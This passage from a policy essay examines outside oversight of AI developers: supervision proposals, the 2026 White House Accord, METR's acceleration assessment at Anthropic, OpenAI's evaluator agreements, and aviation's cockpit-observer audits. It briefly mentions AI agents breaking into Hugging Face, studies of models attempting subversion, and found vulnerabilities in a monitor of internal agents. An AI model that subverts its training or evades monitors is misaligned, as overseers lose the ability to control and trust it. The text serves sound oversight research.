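The centre's leaders also had a case. They were running an engineering project with a funder to satisfy, and could reasonably expect each section to produce something the others could use, such as practical advice on safety. Much of Rabinow's work was conceptual, and a biologist might well not have known how to use it. The fullest account of the dispute also comes from the side that lost, so outsiders should be slow to assign blame.

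In designing an observer's job, who has the power to decide matters more than who was right in this case. Rabinow was part of the organisation he was studying, and its leaders could judge whether he was useful to them. That standard is fair for a collaborator, but it doesn't suit an observer, whose most important finding may be one the director never wanted. An AI company could replace an ethnographer who asks awkward questions with an engineer who helps fix the monitoring, and sincerely think it had improved the programme. The access agreement should therefore let only someone outside the company decide whether to replace the observer.

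### Supervisors with legal powers

Michael Bennett proposes something close to bank supervision in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on work by Peter Wills. Supervisors could demand almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff. They would start with how the company manages risk and investigate further if something looked wrong, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. Wills would also let them delay, forbid or reverse the release of a model. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* points out that bank supervisors can review new products before they go on sale and require changes.

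Bennett argues that embedded observation suits industries that are complex and change quickly, and where companies have a reason to game fixed rules. It is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great damage and there are few companies. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The same staffing for five AI companies would take 75 to 100 people, three to four times the 25 technical staff METR has listed.

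Bennett doesn't think these supervisors would need to be based at the companies. Nuclear inspectors have to be on site, but bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and in Britain they mostly do. The exception would be close study of a model's internals, which is safer on the company's premises. Remote supervision seems right for reviewing logs and chat. But Bennett also notes that bankers whose messages are open to supervisors can still talk privately in person, and someone in the building is more likely to notice that.

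Bennett concedes that supervision makes capture worse, because supervisors have a lot of discretion and do much of their work in secret. Besides rotation and limits on later jobs, the remedies Wills lists from banking include having more than one agency share supervision and examining the same question at several companies at once. Examining several companies at once could be especially useful in AI, because an observer who has seen only one company's reviews has nothing to compare them with.

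### Evaluators backed by the White House

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also wants a permanent presence inside AI companies, but staffed by people from an organisation such as METR rather than by officials. At any time, a few of them would be reading the company's internal chat, eating in its cafeteria, looking through logs and asking to talk to executives. They would also investigate incidents. If they found something alarming, they could report it directly to the government, which would decide what to do.

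Leicht thinks the government lacks the expertise to observe AI developers itself. Several agencies also want to run AI policy, and skills built up in one could be wasted if another took charge. Independent evaluators already have good relationships with the companies' safety teams, who would probably say less if a government official joined their channel. Leicht also considers embedding independent evaluators less intrusive than placing government staff in private companies, a practice he associates with the Chinese Communist Party.

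Leicht would prefer a law but doesn't expect one in time. Meanwhile, the White House could tell the companies that it wants evaluators inside, and they would probably agree because they would fear the consequences of refusing. Formal agreements, an industry body and eventually a law could follow.

A president could quickly get an observer into a company with a phone call, but the observer's position would then depend on the administration's goodwill. The president could probably have the observer removed, or replaced with somebody friendlier, in the same way. Leicht accepts that the plan replaces one worrying concentration of power with another, but thinks it is still worthwhile.

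On capture, Leicht argues that evaluators can risk being tougher once the government requires their presence, though he admits that social ties would remain an open problem. Beim's findings at the New York Fed suggest that Leicht is too optimistic about how much a mandate would help.

### Licensed verifiers and the choice of auditor

Other proposals give the government a less direct role. The state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, or IVOs, which would compete to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball has argued for a version that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than officials do and to keep their standards more up to date.

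LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers. Competition between verifiers might then reward the most lenient, as it seems to have done in Gujarat. The state's power to revoke a verifier's licence should discourage leniency, but the state first has to detect it. In Gujarat, that took a second team with its own instruments.

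LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a good reason to assess the risk carefully. The incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. If an accident could cost $500 billion and the insurer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $480 billion. Insurers also have little reason to publish what they find, so the public might learn only that a developer was insured.

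The government could also choose the verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government accredit them and carry out the main checks itself. Developers would still pick some verifiers, but the government would assign others, eventually one for each area of risk, and could order extra examinations when it had cause. Of the AI proposals here, this is the closest to the Gujarat system, although it relies on officials choosing well, whereas Gujarat used a random draw.

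### The White House Accord

As of December 2026, the main national commitment to outside auditing in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies are to have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

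The Accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what the Accord asks. The Accord's text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

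The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will implement technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

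Four weeks is not long to find an auditor, agree on access and check for conflicts of interest, so a company that already works with an outside evaluator may name that one. The wording has also shifted. The Accord calls for an auditor to assess whether the company's controls work, which requires looking at what staff do, but a company could read "monitor model safety" as a request for more model tests.

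Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Under these terms, a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair. For now, each company chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace it the next year. The board committee would offer more protection if it appointed the auditor and had to approve any dismissal.

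### State laws and federal bills

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on what auditors can see, how long the results must be kept and what must be published. Because the audit is annual, an auditor could comply without spending a month inside the company.

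A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five licensed verifiers on a trial basis, according to LawAI. A developer with a certificate from one of them would be better placed in court but not immune. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators could consider a bill early in 2027.

Accounts differ on whether California's SB 813 passed. LawAI says that the bill, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed. Transparency Coalition, writing in late October, lists it among the measures enacted in 2026 and describes it as a request for a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for verifiers. The legislature probably passed a weaker version without the shield. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it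 from offering or conducting an AI audit. A sociologist planning to check safety claims at Anthropic or OpenAI should find out whether that work counts as an audit under AB 1405.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and covers roughly five companies. They would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier.

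If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it. Its rule for the top tier comes closer to embedded observation than any of the other measures, since a verifier could comply by stationing people inside the company. But the developer would typically still choose and pay the verifier.

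## The 2026 trials inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI started letting evaluators in before any law required it. In September 2026, their chief executives promised to give outsiders about the same access as employees, and by mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators they had chosen themselves. Most of this work has just begun, so METR's assessment at Anthropic is the main evidence of what such an arrangement can produce.

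### The pledges and the first agreements

Amodei made his pledge in a post that also called on the industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. People in the field were already alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, as NPR and Mowshowitz recount.

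"Employee-like" is a loose standard, because a recruiter and a research lead at the same company can open very different files. But nearly all employees can read the general chat channels and ask a colleague a question without permission.

Anthropic moved first. By mid-October it was working with Accenture, a large consulting company, on what it called an embedded evaluation, and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Accenture presumably knows more than METR about how large organisations follow their own procedures, which would help check claims about practice. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced that they would work together to get large firms using Claude. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it. Accenture is big enough to do without Anthropic's business,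 but it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that they could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto their published risk analysis. Anthropic could still require redactions.

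Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works only if enough of the evidence remains after redaction for readers to follow the reasoning.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting about a month before the pledges and ending two weeks after the October announcement. It is therefore mostly evidence about an older arrangement, in which METR asked for information and Anthropic decided whether to provide it.

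METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, they could improve faster than a company can update its safeguards or outsiders can check them. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

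The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about 28 person-weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, one or two a week, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It also learned when each model had become available to most of the company's employees. Outsiders normally know only when a model launched, so they can't tell how long staff had already been using it to build the next one, and they may never hear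 of a model the company doesn't release.

For this assessment, METR studied records of what the unreleased models could do but didn't test the models themselves. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to try them.

Separately, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as METR (2026) described on 1 September. For ten business days, METR could query the model through an API and read its reasoning. It ran a few tasks, including one in which the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This was a conventional model evaluation with some extra documents, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

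Anthropic also dropped one part of the embedded assessment midway, METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the decision wasn't a response to a bad result. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety work. But the check was the part of the plan closest to an audit of the company's practices, and METR could only report that it had not happened.

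METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which is roughly the right safeguard when an assessor discusses a job with the company. Readers know about the offer only because METR chose to report it.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

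The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or how to analyse them. Under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

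Including models from other developers in the analysis lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. But scores from the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

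METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute had not caused the speedup, but was much less sure of the 80% estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

The interviews helped explain how AI might be having this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also had results from informal polls on the company's Slack, which staff answered with emojis. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

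These answers could be consistent with a company improving its models only twice as fast. An engineer might spend five weeks of a ten-week project working and the other five waiting for training runs. Doing the work twelve times as fast would cut the project to about 5.4 weeks, which is less than twice as fast overall. People may also exaggerate in emoji polls, and METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. An observer who followed a few engineers for two weeks could have found out how far each explanation is true.

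### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

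Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling up models safely, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other labs go faster.

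This is a respectable reason, since anyone worried that AI development is moving too quickly should hesitate before publishing what speeds it up. But it also applies to almost any good evidence about acceleration, because an explanation of why Anthropic got faster could also help its competitors get faster. If that is enough to justify a redaction, readers will always have to take an assessor's word about acceleration. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

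The redactions don't seem to have hidden a harsher verdict. METR's published conclusion was more worrying than Anthropic's own public statements, and NPR reports that it prompted calls for new regulation. But because of the redactions, readers couldn't tell whether METR was right. They could learn that the ratio might be 1.1 or 2.9, but couldn't see the evidence that led most of the team to settle on about two.

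METR had published another review on 20 October under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments. By contrast, Anthropic cut a great deal from the assessment published under the later terms.

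That doesn't mean the veto was better for readers. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly light review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on eleven weeks of confidential material. An assessor with deeper access learns more secrets, so the company will want to keep a larger share of the findings private. Better access will therefore help the public less than it helps the assessor unless the rules on redaction improve too.

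One possible remedy is to show the full evidence to a second group of qualified people outside the company, such as another evaluator or a government institute. They could confirm that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion without publishing it. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would not have to rely on METR alone. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, which is another reason for a second review.

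### The private and public risk reports

METR also compared the private version of an Anthropic risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, with the public version published on 14 August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private numbers to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two".

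The public statement wasn't false, since Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was.

The difference affected whether Anthropic's models had reached the early warning threshold. In its review of the report, METR thought they plausibly had. Readers of the public version could not know how narrow the margin was until METR's review came out twelve weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at double the old rate, it made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it used to make in about twenty-four.

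METR's August and October figures measure somewhat different things. The risk report was about how much AI speeds up research, while the November assessment estimated how fast the models were improving for any reason, so the November estimate doesn't prove that the threshold had been crossed in July.

METR needed the private document to find that the caveat was missing from the public version, but it didn't need to work inside the company. It could not tell from the two texts who had removed the caveat or whether anyone had objected.

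### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each group will examine particular questions and have access to the resources it needs. Depending on the project, these may include source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and conversations with the people doing the work.

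METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it produces. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, records of what the model did during training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Within those limits, METR will decide what to look for.

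The other METR project will test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research have already spent three weeks inside OpenAI on a similar exercise and found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems. METR hasn't verified this, but the new assessment could give it a chance to. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement for the assessment.

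Transluce will first spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, beginning in early December. It will review selected tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and try some of its own tools on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

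Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public will see its results on the released models but not on the one used only inside OpenAI, where some of the worst risks may arise. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management. The committee will be able to ask questions about the internal model, but outsiders won't know whether the report gives it reason to.

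Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, because the work may make OpenAI's models safer but doesn't check the company's claims on anyone else's behalf. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

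### Apollo's terms and the attestation rule

Apollo Research has the longest fixed term, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look at whether training rewards subversion, whether strong tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One public report will cover training, and a second will cover the other three questions.

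OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. On paper, this is better than Anthropic's right to remove anything non-public, but almost everything unfavourable that Apollo finds inside OpenAI will also be confidential, so OpenAI will usually have an acceptable reason to request its removal. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

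The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody read the alerts from one group of agents in October. Apollo could check the monitoring system, and if the records show that nobody opened those alerts, it could publish the finding without attestation. If the system doesn't record who opened what, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. OpenAI might do so, perhaps after checking with the team. If it declined, Apollo could write that it had been unable to report something relevant to its third question.

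The rule is sensible because engineers can be wrong, and an offhand remark is poor evidence for a serious accusation. It encourages Apollo to treat conversations as leads and then look for better evidence. Technical facts usually leave some trace, so for these the rule may do little more than delay when readers learn them.

Under Apollo's rule, social researchers would lose most of their findings. If four engineers say they have stopped raising doubts because nothing comes of it, researchers can't establish that independently from logs, and it is hard to imagine a company formally confirming it. Van Maanen could print what police officers told him because he had promised them only anonymity. Apollo's rule would have required him to ask the department to confirm that its officers resented their superiors.

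A refusal could still be informative. If Apollo asks for attestation ten times and OpenAI declines seven, readers will want to know why, but they won't be able to tell whether OpenAI declined because the claims were false, impossible for it to check, or true and embarrassing. It would help if OpenAI had to choose from a few stated reasons, such as "we believe this is incorrect" or "this is confidential".

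NPR reports that OpenAI has also approved a list of employees Apollo can talk to, and that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who has a serious worry but is not on the list would presumably have to let the company know they wanted to talk, and after the dismissals on OpenAI's safety team, many would probably decide not to.

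### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge

Critics immediately said that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz calls the evaluators good choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's 12 September promise.

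The evaluators don't dispute the gap. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo Research had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and it called its own project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

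Both descriptions seem accurate. Apollo will probably see training data and checkpoints that most OpenAI employees never open, but not the chat channels that nearly all of them use. The data is more useful than the chat for questions such as whether training rewards subversion. But Apollo also wants to find out whether any model has attempted subversion during internal use, which requires knowing which alerts staff dismissed and what they said about them. Much of that is likely to be in Slack.

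Starting narrowly is reasonable when neither side has done this before, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that Transluce intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. OpenAI is harder to excuse for promising one thing in September and announcing another in November without explaining the difference. It could have said that employee-like access had turned out to be difficult and given a date for providing it.

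### The arrangements compared

| Evaluator and company | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews; close to employee access for six people from October | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | None; free tokens | METR controls its conclusions; Anthropic can redact anything non-public, and METR can disclose that it did | Anthropic |
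| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months | Unclear; OpenAI provides tools and compute | Two reports; redactions, but not merely for bad news; attestation for what staff say | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | None; OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI; Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
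| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from one large training run; a second project on monitoring | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI |

The last column is nearly the same in every row because all this access still depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper concerns, but a company could interpret "confidentiality" broadly enough to exclude someone whose past publications were awkward for it.

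On paper, METR's October access at Anthropic is the broadest of these, and Transluce's terms are the easiest for readers to judge because it has set them out in detail. No arrangement combines that breadth of access with that much detail about its terms. An evaluator with METR's level of access and a public log of refused requests like Transluce's would be in a stronger position than any of the five.

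### What nobody is studying

None of the announced projects includes ethnographic work on how staff make safety decisions. Apollo, Transluce and METR are studying models, tests and monitoring systems at OpenAI, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models. METR's assessment at Anthropic came closest because it involved interviews, but these were mainly about how fast research was going. Accenture might look at the organisation itself, but a consultant's review of procedures would not be ethnography.

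The August risk report contains good examples of what this leaves out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A technical evaluator could identify the unfiltered chats and check them for dangerous answers. It would take someone who knew the teams to find out whether anybody noticed in those eleven months, whom they told, and why the filters stayed off.

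The missing caveat about the factor of two raises the same kind of question. Somebody presumably decided, between the private and public versions, that readers didn't need to know Anthropic might already have passed it. This could have been a lawyer worried about competitors, a communications manager who wanted a shorter sentence, or a researcher who thought two was too high. An observer sitting with the drafting team in early August might have heard the discussion, but METR's assessment didn't begin until 12 August, two days before the report came out.

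## Observation compared with document audits and model evaluations

Nobody has yet had an ethnographer, a document auditor and a model tester check the same claim at the same AI company, but other industries have used several methods side by side for decades. Airlines are the fullest comparison, because they already had check flights, incident reports and flight recorders when they began putting observers in the cockpit.

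### Observers in the cockpit

In 1994 managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using what they had learned in a new course on working better as a crew. They could watch crews only in simulators and on line checks, which are flights where an examiner assesses the pilots. Many managers thought these exposed weak flying skills but gave a poor picture of how crews normally worked together. So Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas to put observers in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on ordinary flights. According to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* by Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), a mixed team from the airline and the university watched more than 450 flights within three months. The method grew into the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA.

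The researchers' main worry was that pilots would fly perfectly only when observed, so LOSA gives pilots a lot of protection. Observers don't write down names, flight numbers or dates. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the findings to discipline a pilot. Any crew can turn the observer away, and if many do, Klinect and colleagues advise suspending the audit at once. After more than 2,200 observed flights, they knew of no pilot disciplined as a result.

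In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), most of the observers are pilots at the airline being audited, ideally nominated by both management and the union. They train for about five days and watch at most 15 flights each, partly because writing up one flight can take three or four hours. A panel then checks the raw records for mistakes, such as an observer marking down a crew for omitting a callout the airline doesn't require. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recommends at least 50 observations for each fleet. It also suggests drawing 10 to 20% of observers from other airlines, because they notice hazards that the airline's own staff have stopped seeing. LOSA isn't quite embedded independent observation, since most of its observers answer to the airline's management in their ordinary jobs.

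Observers found errors on most flights, though most of the errors did no harm. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports at least one error on about 80% of more than 4,500 flights, with an average of about three per flight. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (Flight Safety Digest, 2005) gives a lower figure, 64%, for 1,310 American flights.

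*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that the LOSA archive held more than 20,000 observations by 2013, and that observers had recorded at least one intentional breach of procedure on 49% of the flights. Typical breaches were doing a checklist from memory or skipping a required altitude callout. Some crews openly discussed breaking the rules while the observer sat behind them. Flights with no deliberate breach averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, while flights with two or more deliberate breaches averaged 7.5. The breaches may not have caused the other errors, because a careless crew would probably commit more of both. But they may be a useful warning sign, and they are easy for an observer to count.

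One example from the archive suggests what the other methods would have missed. Air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable sooner, and insisted when the first officer offered to follow it. The captain never told the controller. A flight recorder would have captured the speed but not the captain overruling the first officer. The captain had little reason to file a report, and would presumably have followed the instruction if an examiner had been on board.

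ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations' aviation agency, describes the same gaps more generally. Crews follow procedures during training and checks, when they have no schedule to keep. Incident reports cover only what crews think is worth reporting, and a shortcut that everybody takes stops looking like an incident. Even honest pilots can't report mistakes they never noticed, and according to Merritt and Klinect, crews failed to notice or didn't respond to about 45% of the errors observers saw.

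This evidence is good, but nobody used every method on the same flights and counted what each one found. Much of it also comes from people who developed LOSA and later helped run an organisation that provides it. Continental Airlines is the best example of an airline acting on LOSA findings. Its 1996 audit exposed problems with checklists and a lack of clear rules on when to abandon a landing. The airline changed its training, and a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that broke its criteria. Other things will have changed at Continental in those four years, and its pilots may also have become better at flying for an observer.

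Observers' counts can also help an airline decide what to fix. In the FAA's example, an error that 5% of crews make may be a problem with those crews, but if 50% make it, the procedure itself is probably bad. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company where half the teams skip a safety check.

The averages don't transfer well from one organisation to another, though. In *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations*, Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) found between 0.86 and 2.5 errors per flight at three airlines. Within one airline, deliberate breaches made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another. Airline crews have far more uniform training and rules than AI engineers do, so an observer should expect at least as much variation between an AI company's teams.

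Cockpits are also unusually easy to observe. Two or three people do the whole job in a few hours, they have a written procedure for nearly every step, and they can't go to another room to talk. A decision to release a model may take weeks and involve dozens of people.

### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in complex systems where one failure quickly leads to another. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, wondered why some organisations doing dangerous work seemed to have far fewer accidents than his argument implied. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and two US Navy aircraft carriers.

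In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found the hierarchy on aircraft carriers less rigid than they had expected. Units planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another and seldom needed an order from above. During landings, a dozen people might listen to the same radio traffic for anything out of place. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if something looked unsafe, and would not be punished for being wrong. The manuals covered individual tasks but not how the crew coordinated them, so an auditor who had read only the manuals would have missed much of what kept people safe.

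The researchers, however, relied partly on the Navy's records for evidence that the carriers were safe. For each landing, crews set four engines that control the cables for stopping the aircraft. The carrier *Enterprise* had reached 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. In a footnote, Rochlin and colleagues explain that crews don't have to report setting errors that they correct, so nobody documents them. The record therefore couldn't show how often the crew had come close to losing an aircraft. Observers on deck could have counted the corrected errors, as LOSA observers do, but the article doesn't give a count.

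Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, points out that the group also deliberately picked organisations with good records and published little about its methods. The researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this line of research, cautions that the units they studied were not necessarily representative of the larger organisations. These limitations would be serious flaws in an audit, though not in a study that sets out to explain success.

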